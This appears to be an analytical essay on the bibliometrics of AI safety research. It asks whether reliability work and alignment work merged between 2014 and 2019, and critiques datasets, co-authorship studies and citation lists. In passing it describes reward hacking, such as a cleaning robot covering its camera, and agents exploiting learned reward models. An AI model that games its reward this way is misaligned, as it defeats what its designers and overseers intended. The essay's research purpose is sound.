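The first version of the data showed fewer arXiv papers in recent years, even though the field was supposed to be growing quickly. The team traced the drop to the reading lists they had collected papers from. Many of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier and had not been updated, so they lacked newer papers.

To fix this, they trained a simple classifier on SPECTER's output to distinguish the curated alignment papers (level 0) from the papers those cite (level 1). They then scored all the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added those that scored at least 75%, a cut-off they chose after looking at the scores of forum posts and skimming papers. With these additions, the count rose rapidly.

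Whether alignment research on arXiv appeared to be shrinking or growing at the end of the decade therefore depended on how the team had collected the papers. The classifier used to repair the collection also reproduced the judgements behind the original list. If the curated papers cited a robustness paper that wasn't on the alignment list, the classifier was trained to treat that paper as not alignment, and would tend to reject similar papers from later years. The classifier also searched only one section of arXiv, while many robustness papers appear under machine learning or computer vision.

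The same problem affects the start of the period, which the repair didn't cover. Kirchner and colleagues started from Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which aimed for complete coverage only of formally written research from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus. Coverage of 2014 and 2015 was patchier because many organisations had no full records going back that far. A chart from this collection would show growth around 2016 even if output had been flat.

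Riedel and Deibel also found a fall, from 73 formal technical papers by safety organisations in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Including other organisations, the total fell from 92 to 82. They suspected several causes, including the pandemic and delays in finding new papers, but couldn't settle on one. They also dated published papers by publication rather than first appearance, so a paper on decision theory that had been available since at least 2017 counts as work from 2020. A study of 2014 to 2019 that used these dates would leave out such papers.

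### How the compilers chose alignment papers

Riedel and Deibel included a paper if concern about transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did) had directly motivated it, even if the paper didn't mention transformative AI. They excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern. They gave adversarial examples as the obvious case of a topic they couldn't include in full, because there were so many papers and most had nearer-term aims.

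The rule suited their purpose, which was partly to help donors assess safety organisations, but it is a bad rule for studying a merger. Their definition of technical safety includes robustness and verification, so the database contains reliability research, but only by people who cared about advanced AI or seemed to. Suppose 50 verification papers appeared in 2019, ten from laboratories with a safety team and 40 from universities. If only the ten got in, every verification paper in the database would have a connection to the alignment community, when the true share was one in five. The rule excludes reliability researchers with no such connection, and they are the evidence that would show the fields hadn't merged.

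In a discussion below the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a machine-learning researcher pointed out that the database included AugMix, a robustness method by Dan Hendrycks and others, but not Hendrycks's paper on common image corruptions from the same year, which had four times as many citations. He thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. The database also included a verification paper he had written with Aditi Raghunathan, but omitted closely related work by Eric Wong and by Jeremy Cohen with Zico Kolter's group. It did list DeepMind papers on almost identical topics, some of which followed up Wong's work.

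Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations rather than large ones, and that asking organisations for their papers was one of the few efficient ways to find relevant work. He added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review as too near-term. For consistency, he said, he would drop most of the DeepMind papers too. He accepted that judging motivation could contribute to a bias towards certain organisations. He thought a verification paper from MIRI would be easier to recognise as safety research because it would probably explain the connection to transformative AI.

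These inconsistencies could produce false evidence of borrowing. If a DeepMind verification paper is on the alignment list and cites Wong's paper, which isn't, an analyst would record a citation from alignment to reliability, even though both are verification papers. Relabelling would also make the alignment literature appear to grow, because a team that began to mention advanced AI would be more likely to get onto the list.

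### Levine and Abbeel on the alignment map

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the most prolific authors differed strongly between clusters, except for Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who wrote a great deal in all five. The lists of leading authors also include Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, Berkeley researchers best known for robot learning. If roboticists were among the most productive authors in alignment research, that would be striking evidence of a merger, or at least of recruitment.

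There are less striking explanations. Abbeel was a founding investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, and CHAI was among the organisations whose output Riedel and Deibel set out to cover. They usually linked a paper to an organisation that was listed as an author's affiliation or as a funder. A CHAI-linked paper still had to pass the test of motivation, but Riedel admitted that the database probably had inconsistencies for CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, which did safety research alongside a lot of other work.

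The library also kept papers that had failed the test and tagged them accordingly. *TAI safety research*, a small set of labelled examples that seems to come from this library, contains a paper on reinforcement learning with learned models of the environment, co-written by Abbeel and labelled "not TAI safety research". A paper by Hélène Plisnier and colleagues on safe reinforcement learning with human advice has the opposite label. If Kirchner and colleagues had imported the whole library without using the tags, they would have included many ordinary robotics papers. But they say they were very conservative about what they included, so they may well have removed those papers.

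Some of the pair's papers belonged there on subject alone. Both had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, and Abbeel's research on it dates to the 2004 paper that became a foundation of CSET's reward learning clusters. This work was useful to alignment researchers but also made sense as robotics. Abbeel also wrote papers with Russell and his students on how a robot should act when it is unsure what a person wants, which count as joint work by any definition.

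Ranking people by number of papers can't separate these cases, and it favours those who publish a lot. Suppose a roboticist wrote 80 papers between 2016 and 2019 and a quarter of them got into the collection, for whatever reason, while an alignment researcher wrote three papers a year and all of them were included. The roboticist would rank higher, with 20 entries to the alignment researcher's 12, even though 60 of the roboticist's 80 papers had nothing to do with the field.

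The dataset could settle much of this. For each arXiv paper, Kirchner and colleagues recorded the authors, the date and, where available, the bibliography. One could check whether each of Levine's and Abbeel's papers has a co-author with an earlier alignment paper, and whether it cites any alignment papers. Papers with neither would probably be there because of the selection rule or because robotics and alignment used the same methods. The check wouldn't take long, provided the analyst used one version of the dataset, because its contents have changed since 2022. StampyAI, a volunteer project, now maintains it. Newer collections such as *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* begin too late to help.

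Until someone does this, the selection rule seems the more likely explanation for most of the two men's prominence. They were already among the most productive authors in robot learning, Abbeel's institution was on the compilers' list, and reward learning had been a robotics topic for years before alignment researchers took it up. The joint papers with Russell's group are the main reason not to attribute all of Abbeel's prominence to selection.

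## Who wrote papers with whom, according to co-authorship studies?

Co-authorship studies count joint work like Abbeel's papers with Russell's group. Only two seem to cover AI safety as a whole. Neither separates reliability research from alignment research, but both are useful, partly because their headline figures look quite different after some arithmetic.

### 200 papers and 1,815 authors

*What Holds AI Safety Together* (2026), by two doctoral students, covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students began with landmark papers, then added others by following X and two forums where safety researchers post, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They compared their selection with four reading lists, including the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

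More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, so at most 90 people are outside it. The students take this to suggest a densely connected community, but most established fields are connected in this way, as Newman's databases showed. The students also found papers by following prominent people, so a paper was more likely to be included if its authors were close to authors already included. The papers also average at least nine authors each, so two papers that share an author can connect many people.

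The students weighted each tie to keep papers with many authors from dominating. They describe the formula as Newman's, but he divides by n − 1, where n is the number of authors on the paper, and they divide by √(n − 1). A joint paper therefore adds √(n − 1) to the total weight of each author's ties, rather than the 1 it would add under Newman's formula. Someone on a single paper with 101 authors gets a total of 10, the same as someone with ten papers that each have one co-author. If the students described their formula correctly, large collaborations count for much more in their network than they would in Newman's.

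They also drew a network of institutions, about 347 of them connected. A paper with n_A authors from institution A and n_B from institution B adds ln(1 + n_A × n_B) to the strength of the tie between them. A ten-author paper split five and five adds ln 26, or 3.3, while one split nine and one adds ln 10, or 2.3. The network's assortativity, apparently by type of institution, is 0.087, which is close to random mixing. The students think this supports their idea that collaboration across institutions holds the field together.

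That figure leaves out a lot of research because only papers with authors from more than one institution create ties. Suppose a laboratory published 20 papers, 18 of them in-house and two with universities. The 18 would have no effect on the coefficient, and the laboratory would look completely open to academia. The students notice elsewhere that the laboratories are insular. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more papers than any institution outside the three, but they rank much lower than elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is higher for institutions tied to other high-scoring ones.

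### Why people with several affiliations stand out

The students measured each author's betweenness, which is high for people who connect the network by lying on many of the shortest paths between others. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most were mid-career researchers who had changed employers, not graduate students who had gone on to a company or non-profit.

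The two percentages agree only if fewer than 302 authors are above the 75th percentile for betweenness. A full quarter of the 1,815 authors would be about 454, and 60% of those is 272, but fewer than 10% of all authors is at most 181. The group is probably smaller than a quarter because most authors have a betweenness of exactly zero. Someone with one paper never lies on a shortest path between others, because all of that person's co-authors already have direct ties to one another. If more than three-quarters of the authors have zero betweenness, the 75th percentile is itself zero, and the group above it can be much smaller than 454.

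This also makes the finding less surprising. An author needs at least two papers to have any betweenness or to change affiliation between papers. Suppose 300 authors had several papers, 170 of them had more than one affiliation, and every author with a single paper had one affiliation. Then 9% of all authors would have several affiliations, compared with 57% of authors with several papers. This gap would appear even if changing jobs did not make an author more likely to connect others. The students should have compared their 60% with the share among authors who had at least two papers, which would probably be far above 10%.

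Even if the finding survives that comparison, it concerns movement between sectors rather than between research fields. A robustness researcher who left Berkeley for OpenAI and kept working on robustness would count as a bridge in this network because she connected a university to a company, but she would not have connected reliability research to alignment research. Researchers also change fields without changing sectors, as when a student moves from verification to reward learning at the same university.

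### A trading zone

The students conclude that AI safety is less like a unified field than a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for places where groups of physicists with different assumptions managed to work together. In their version, universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while each stays independent. They argue that dense clusters of similar institutions, joined by ties between different kinds of institution, would be unexpected in either a fully unified field or a set of separate but overlapping communities.

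There is little evidence that reliability and alignment formed a trading zone, which would involve lasting borrowing and some recruitment without a merger. An assortativity of 0.087 is close to what a unified field would produce, since people in such a field would pay little attention to one another's employers. Dense clusters are also normal in co-authorship networks, since these consist of teams. To favour the trading zone over the alternatives, the students would need to say what numbers to expect under each alternative, which they don't do.

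The interpretation also came before the result. In March 2025, Anna Thieser, one of the students, and the Columbia sociologist Gil Eyal presented it in the *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* at Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society. Their evidence then was 168 job advertisements from the careers site 80,000 Hours. There's nothing wrong with taking an idea from one kind of data to another, but already holding the idea helps explain why they saw a coefficient near zero as confirmation.

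### The commenters and the replies

The students had asked readers to check the corpus, and several thought it was too small. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, would alone add about 185 papers. Including similar programmes would bring the corpus to perhaps 400 or 500. The same commenter suggested that fellowships might explain why universities looked so central. A fellow may list a graduate school on a paper whose mentor works at a company, so the university appears to be the collaborator even though the work happened elsewhere. The students agreed that this could be an artefact and said they would check how common it was.

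The rule for assigning papers to institutions can greatly change an institution's count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which counts papers at three machine-learning conferences, credits Google DeepMind with 107 safety papers if any author's affiliation is enough, but 42 if the company's own authors must have led the work. Fellowships are less of a problem for the years up to 2019, since MATS didn't exist yet.

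Another commenter, josh l, objected that the corpus amounts to what a few forums and syllabuses treat as canon, and that this shapes the conclusions. The commenter said that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, and that even a strict filter would leave a much larger and different population. Thieser replied that every sample chosen by judgement is opinionated, which was why they had asked for comments. They had considered using citations but found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a field of posts and preprints, and they were more interested in collaboration than in influence.

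This seems a fair defence of studying co-authorship, but not of studying only 200 papers. The corpus is less than 1% of the size of the literature that ETO estimates for 2017 to 2022 alone. The reading lists that shaped it come from people who already see safety as one subject, so a verification paper that no alignment researcher had recommended was unlikely to be included. When a reader asked for a larger, less selective corpus, one of the students agreed that it would be an important check and said they planned to try it eventually. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared these would distort the picture of such a fragmented field.

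Commenters also asked for a comparison with research on AI capabilities. Thieser said they had been thinking of another area of computer science, or of blockchain design. Some comparison is needed to tell whether 0.087 is unusual. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) traced collaboration between companies and universities at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023, and reported significant changes. They took affiliations from the papers' PDFs because the usual databases miss articles and omit details. If collaboration between companies and universities was changing across all of AI, some of what the students found in safety research may have little to do with safety.

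The students promised a follow-up post once readers' corrections were in, but none seems to have appeared. The closest is *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper by Thieser, Jack LaViolette and Eyal on the programme of a sociology conference in August 2026. Its abstract repeats that people with hybrid credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds, and gives no new figures. Nobody seems to have published a separate network for 2015 to 2019 either. Anyone could make one from the public list of 200 papers, but probably only a few dozen date from those years, so one prolific group could determine the result.

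### Safety and ethics authors, 2020 to 2025

Roytburg and Miller did a much larger study, starting with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. Four of the conferences were on machine learning and AI in general, five on language processing and three on ethics or security. Searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms narrowed the papers to 11,831. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the search terms had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so the researchers used a language model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts. The final set had 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

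They checked the language model against two human annotators on 120 papers and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the humans. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, but 0.925 is the uncorrected agreement, 111 out of 120. If each annotator accepted about half the papers, the true kappa would be 0.85, which is still good and doesn't threaten the results.

Each paper's score is the share of its matched terms that are on the safety list. Papers that score 1 are pure safety (2,874), those that score 0 are pure ethics (2,959), and the rest are mixed (609). A paper on how "out-of-distribution" images affect "facial recognition" would be mixed, because the first term is on the safety list and the second is on the ethics list. Authors get scores in the same way from all their papers. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, so it leaves out most newcomers,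 whose habits would be especially informative about a merger.

Homophily, the share of ties between authors in the same field, is 83.1% in this network. Safety authors have 73.5% of their ties with other safety authors, and ethics authors have 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every cross-field tie, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so the overall share is 4.92/5.92, or 83.1%.

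The exact match means that the calculation used two groups, although half of the 4,564 authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller can't have dropped the mixed authors, because then there would be no cross-field ties to count. The terms in any paper that a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote together would make at least one of them mixed. Most likely they assigned each mixed author to the side closer to the author's score. If so, 83.1% is the share of ties between people who lean the same way, and their claim that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one side is too strong.

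The same ratios give an assortativity of about 0.66, after adjusting for the 50.6% homophily expected by chance. This is slightly above the 0.62 Newman found for sexual partnerships by race in San Francisco.

Some of this separation comes from the method. Co-authors share at least one paper, which helps determine both of their labels. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, and each author had three papers and took the majority label. Two people who had written one paper together would then have the same label 62.5% of the time, not 50%. Shuffling labels among authors, one of the two null models that Roytburg and Miller used, doesn't allow for this, because it gives co-authors unrelated labels. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels. The real homophily would probably still be well above that baseline, but by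 less than in the published comparison.

### Deleting the leading authors

Roytburg and Miller then removed the authors with the most ties, a hundred at a time. Homophily rose to 85.8% after the first hundred, 89.7% after 200, 90.5% after 300 and 90.7% after 400. Removing all 400, the best-connected 9% of authors, cut the cross-field share of ties from 16.9% to 9.3%. The ties between safety and ethics do depend on leading authors, but more than half of the original share remained, a smaller drop than their description of a handful of critical brokers might suggest.

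Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking those that share an author. Homophily there is only 71.2%, and 46.5% of safety papers' ties are with other safety papers. They infer that a few people who write on both sides make the literature look more integrated than its authors are. The same could happen with reliability and alignment, where one person with ten robustness papers and ten alignment papers would create 100 cross-field ties between papers, even if no one else changed their habits.

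Their headline figure concerns the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors. The top 5% of authors, about 228 people, carry 88.1% of these paths. (The abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) This sounds like two communities that would lose touch without a small elite, until one looks at the null models:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
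|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of this concentration remains when the labels are shuffled, as with the share of the top 1%. The boundary between safety and ethics accounts for at most 1.7 percentage points of the 88.1%, and at most 4.5 points at any stage of the deletion.

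The gap is bigger in the comparison with rewired ties, at 11 points at the start and 38 after 100 deletions. Rewiring breaks up the teams, so this gap suggests that real research teams depend heavily on a few well-connected people to link them. This is probably true within safety and within ethics as well as between them.

Roytburg and Miller emphasize the top 1% of authors, whose share of the paths falls from 58.0% to 13.2% after 50 deletions and to zero after 100. They call this extreme fragility and say it far exceeds that of the null models. But the share also falls to zero in both null models, and after 50 deletions it is slightly higher in the network with shuffled labels (14.1%) than in the real one. The top 1% is about 46 people, and the deletions start with the best-connected authors, so 100 deletions probably left nobody in the top 1% for a path to run through.

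Their evidence on distance is more modest and therefore more convincing. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-field and same-field pairs is one percentage point and no longer significant. Ethics authors are slightly less likely to be connected to one another within five steps (15.0%) than to safety authors (16.9%). The two communities are somewhat further apart than expected by chance, but the gap isn't large.

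### What carries over to reliability and alignment

None of these percentages measures the tie between reliability and alignment, because the safety category contains both. The list of safety terms includes "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" as well as "distributional shift" and "mathematical guarantees", and the instructions to the language model define AI safety as including both value alignment and robustness. The 73.5% would be the same whether the robustness authors on the safety side had written only with each other or had all worked with alignment researchers.

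The published list of terms also omits "adversarial examples" and "safe reinforcement learning", so the safety category probably lacks many reliability papers that never mention wider safety concerns. Those papers are the most likely to be unconnected to alignment research, so splitting the category into reliability and alignment would tend to make the two literatures look more closely connected than they were.

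A co-authorship study of reliability and alignment research would still be worth doing. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data, so someone could relabel the 2,874 safety papers as robustness, verification, safe reinforcement learning or alignment. The earliest year in the data is 2020, with 510 papers across safety and ethics. Some of that work dates from 2019, because papers for the 2020 editions of AAAI and ICLR were due that September. An analyst would need to assign each person's field from papers written before 2020, or the labelling problem would return.

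Other work separates the topics but doesn't record who wrote with whom. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces flows from eras through about 115 organisations to research directions, and shows the first technical directions appearing in a burst between 2015 and 2017. But its links connect events rather than co-authors, and its compiler warns that the number of events reflects how densely they were collected. The conference count, which treats adversarial robustness as its own subdomain, records which organisations and funders were connected to each safety paper. Five of its nine papers from 2019 were connected to an organisation or funder it lists as active in safety, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. This suggests that the few papers that looked like AI safety at those conferences in 2019 came largely from people already in the safety community, but nine papers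 are too few to show much about whom those people worked with.

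## What did leading papers of 2014 to 2019 cite, and who wrote the joint ones?

The remaining evidence is in the papers' bylines and reference lists, which are easy to check. A few famous papers can illustrate the ties between the fields but can't support statistics. They are also the ones people in other fields are most likely to have read, so they probably make reliability and alignment research look closer than they were.

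### Four reference lists

A balanced comparison would take several landmark papers from each of the four literatures. The four papers compared here include none from verification, but they are enough to show how such a comparison works and where it can go wrong.

The robustness paper is *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked the panda photograph. They also tested a defence called adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. On a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

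Two papers represent safe reinforcement learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO, an algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes that aims to keep the expected cost close to its limit at every step of training. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that starts with a controller that is safe in a small region, tries new actions only where its model predicts that the system can still recover, and enlarges the region as it learns. In simulation, the algorithm learned to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall.

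*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the obvious choice for alignment, although it isn't purely an alignment paper.

The coding rule assigns each reference to one literature by the main subject of the cited work, regardless of who wrote it or how the citing sentence describes it. Risk-averse and worst-case versions of reinforcement learning count as safe reinforcement learning. Work on attacks or shifted data counts as robustness, and proofs that a controller is stable count as verification. Older work on inferring rewards from behaviour counts as neither alignment nor reliability, because it was written for robotics or for machine learning in general.

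| Paper | Year | Safe reinforcement learning | Robustness | Verification | Alignment | All references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | 2014 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | About 20 |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | 10 | 19 | 7 | 26 | 170 |
| Achiam and colleagues | 2017 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2017 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 40 |

The zeros in the first row mean little because Goodfellow and his co-authors were writing 18 months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, when there was hardly any technical alignment research to cite. *Concrete Problems* could not cite either of the 2017 papers.

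Some other counts depend on borderline classifications. If proofs of stability did not count as verification, Berkenkamp and colleagues would have no verification references and *Concrete Problems* would have four. Excluding work on shifted data would cut the robustness count for *Concrete Problems* from 19 to eight, and counting older work on learning rewards as alignment would raise its alignment count from 26 to 30. One of the ten safe reinforcement learning works that Achiam and colleagues cite, "Safe Policy Iteration", uses "safe" to mean that each update should not make performance worse.

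Sorting papers by author instead of subject would create stranger errors. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite the paper that introduced TensorFlow, the software they used. Its many authors include Chris Olah and Dan Mané, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Ian Goodfellow. An algorithm that sorted this way could easily record the citation as a tie to alignment or robustness.

Subject labels can mislead too. The only robustness reference in the same list is the paper by Szegedy and others that first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite it for a way to bound how sharply a network's output can change with its input, and they don't discuss adversarial examples.

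The table seems to show that alignment researchers read reliability research while reliability researchers largely ignored alignment. Amodei and colleagues cite 62 works from the four literatures, of which 36 (58%) are reliability research. The two safe reinforcement learning papers together cite 37 such works, of which two (5%) are on alignment.

The relative sizes of the two literatures could explain most of the elevenfold difference in raw shares. Suppose that alignment papers made up a tenth of the combined literature, as in the invented corpus used earlier. Chance alone would then give Amodei and colleagues about 56 reliability references, so the ratio of observed to expected is 0.65. It would give the two safe reinforcement learning papers 3.7 alignment references, for a ratio of 0.54. The numbers are too small to support the opposite conclusion, because a single extra alignment reference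 would raise the 0.54 to 0.81.

### Where the references fall in *Concrete Problems*

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a poorly designed system, and sort their five problems by what goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking occur when the designer has specified the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the objective is right but impractical to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems when the objective is right but the learning process goes wrong. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which might cover its camera so that it sees no mess, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

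Mapping the references onto the paper's parts shows something the totals hide. A work that appears in two parts counts in both.

| Part of the paper | Alignment | Safe reinforcement learning | Robustness | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward hacking | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Scalable oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe exploration | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Distributional shift | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
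| Introduction, overview and related efforts | 15 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The discussions of safe exploration and distributional shift cite no alignment works. The discussions of side effects and reward hacking cite 12 between them, and the other 14 appear only in the introduction, the overview and a survey of related efforts near the end. So the paper put the literatures side by side more than it combined them. Co-citation would still link all of them, as it does for any survey of several topics.

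The two literatures meet in two places. In one, Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, compared with what would have happened under a safe but unambitious plan. They liken this to reachability analysis, a method from control theory and verification for finding which states a system can reach. Alignment research may have borrowed from verification here, though they call their idea only "somewhat reminiscent" of the older work.

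The other connection between the fields is more substantial. Suppose a neural network learns to score how clean a room looks, and a robot's reward is this score. The robot then searches for whatever makes the score as high as possible, much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier. A weakness that adversarial examples reveal is therefore one that a reward-seeking agent could also find by itself. Amodei and colleagues cite the two founding papers on adversarial examples to make this point, and suggest adversarial training as a partial remedy. Here a result from robustness research changes what an alignment researcher might do, but a citation count would weigh it the same as a passing mention.

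The empty row for scalable oversight is also misleading. Much of that discussion draws on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, but the essay appears only in a footnote, so a bibliographic database that reads only reference lists would miss it. The other references there are to ordinary machine learning, such as methods for learning from partly labelled data.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original as a survey and taxonomy of 170 papers. The original's reference list does have 170 entries, but only 62 belong to any of the four literatures under the coding rule. The others include papers on Go and video games, econometrics from the 1950s, and work on privacy and fairness, so the full list is a poor guide to the safety literature of 2016.

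Amodei and colleagues do not present the fields as merged. They list several other communities that had thought about safety. One studies physical systems under computer control and had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They note that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. Another is a "futurist community" that includes MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Amodei and colleagues credit MIRI with studying several of the same issues, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and distinguish their own empirical approach from MIRI's. They present themselves as machine-learning researchers, which seems to conflict with CSET's placement of their paper among the futurists.

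### Who was already in contact in 2016

Three of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford author, had already worked on both reliability and alignment. The reference list includes his 2012 paper with Russ Tedrake on verifying that a physical system stays within a region, his 2015 essay on the long-term safety of AI, and his 2016 paper on defending crowdsourced ratings against dishonest raters. Assigning him to one field would mean choosing between the two, and a study that started in 2014 would miss the verification paper.

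The acknowledgements show contacts that a co-authorship network would miss. Amodei and colleagues thank Ian Goodfellow, who is known for his work on adversarial examples. They also thank Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Stuart Russell on how robots can learn what people want, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. So by mid-2016, at least one leading robustness researcher was discussing alignment with people who worked on it. How much Goodfellow contributed is unknown, since authors thank people for anything from a single conversation to a long correspondence.

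The papers differ more clearly in their funding than in their citations. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme. A security research centre backed by the US National Science Foundation supported Achiam, and the project also had help from Siemens and Berkeley Deep Drive, a self-driving car programme. Berkenkamp and colleagues thank Swiss and Canadian public funders and a joint centre of ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Society. Nothing suggests that AI safety money drew either Achiam's or Berkenkamp's safe reinforcement learning team towards alignment.

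### What the safe reinforcement learning papers took from alignment

Both 2017 papers cite *Concrete Problems* once, near the start. Achiam and colleagues cite it alongside a 2012 paper by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel to support the claim that safe exploration matters. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite it for the claim that safety in reinforcement learning is still largely an open problem. Neither paper's method depends on it, and neither paper cites Bostrom, MIRI or Russell's work on learning human preferences.

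Both citations are also to the reliability half of *Concrete Problems*. If an analyst classified *Concrete Problems* as a reliability paper, which its section on safe exploration would partly justify, neither safe reinforcement learning paper would have any alignment citations. Much of reliability research's apparent attention to alignment after 2016 could depend on how an analyst labels this one paper.

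These researchers cited each other's work within about a year. Amodei and colleagues had cited two 2016 papers by members of Berkenkamp's team, one on tuning robots under safety constraints and one on safe exploration. They had also cited earlier papers by Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, who later co-wrote *Constrained Policy Optimization*. But the citations in both directions were about safe exploration, which both groups already regarded as a problem in reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence that safe reinforcement learning researchers had taken any interest in corrigibility or reward hacking.

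The ideas were closer than one would guess from the citations. Amodei and colleagues argue that a designer who asks a robot to do a task usually wants it done subject to common-sense constraints. Achiam and colleagues start from the observation that stating a reward and some constraints is often easier than building everything into the reward.

One of their simulations shows why. A four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a small fixed penalty for leaving the area, the robot ignored the boundary. With a penalty five times larger, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward. CPO adjusted the penalty during training and largely kept to the limit.

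An alignment researcher could read that experiment as a study of side effects and of how hard it is to write a reward function that matches the designer's intent, though Achiam and colleagues don't make the connection. The similarity would have made a later collaboration easier, and one followed in 2019.

### Robustness and verification researchers on their own terms

Some leading robustness researchers justified their work by its value for security. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, all at MIT, treats an attack as a worst-case optimisation problem. The attacker may change an image in any way within a small fixed limit, and the defender trains the network to minimise the damage from the worst such change. Mądry and colleagues call the result a "concrete security guarantee". An alignment researcher worried about an agent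 that exploits its reward model could use the same method, but the paper's justification does not depend on that concern.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and others, including Goodfellow, argues that much of this research had drifted away from real security. It says that anyone who studies a particular set of rules for attackers in a security context should be able to give at least one convincing case where those rules apply. An attacker who wants to get a banned picture past a filter, for example, has no reason to make only changes that people can't see. Gilmer and his co-authors allow for hypothetical future threats but prefer real-world scenarios. That preference sets the paper apart from the part of alignment research that concerned systems nobody had yet built.

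Alignment research first drew on verification work about ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the agenda that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote for the 2015 open letter, has a section on verification. Its examples are seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and a US defence programme for building secure software. Neither involves machine learning, and few verification methods for machine learning existed at the time. *Reluplex* (2017), the tool that Katz and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance networks, could verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

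*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry of Berkeley, came out in the same month as *Concrete Problems*. It draws heavily on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking hardware and software. Several of its references concern specification mining, which infers a formal requirement from existing designs or from examples of how a system behaves. Reward learning is closely related, because in both cases a machine has to recover an intention that nobody has written down.

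At least some verification researchers acted on the resemblance. In 2017 the same three people and Anca Dragan published a method for learning a reward function from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. Dragan worked on human-robot interaction at Berkeley and belonged to CHAI, Russell's centre. Judged by its authors' earlier papers, this was joint work between verification and alignment, and it came from a university rather than a large laboratory. But the classification again depends heavily on the label, because Dragan was a roboticist, the paper appeared at a robotics conference, and CSET's map would probably have put it in a reward learning cluster with other work on robots.

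Verification researchers also had ties to the other reliability literatures. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a Berkeley toolkit for testing systems that contain machine-learning components, cites work on adversarial inputs and on shielding. A shield is a monitor that checks each action a learning agent proposes and replaces any that would break a formal safety rule. If verification, robustness and safe reinforcement learning were converging in these years, an analyst could mistake that for a merger with alignment, particularly in a study that groups all four under "AI safety".

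### *AI Safety Gridworlds*

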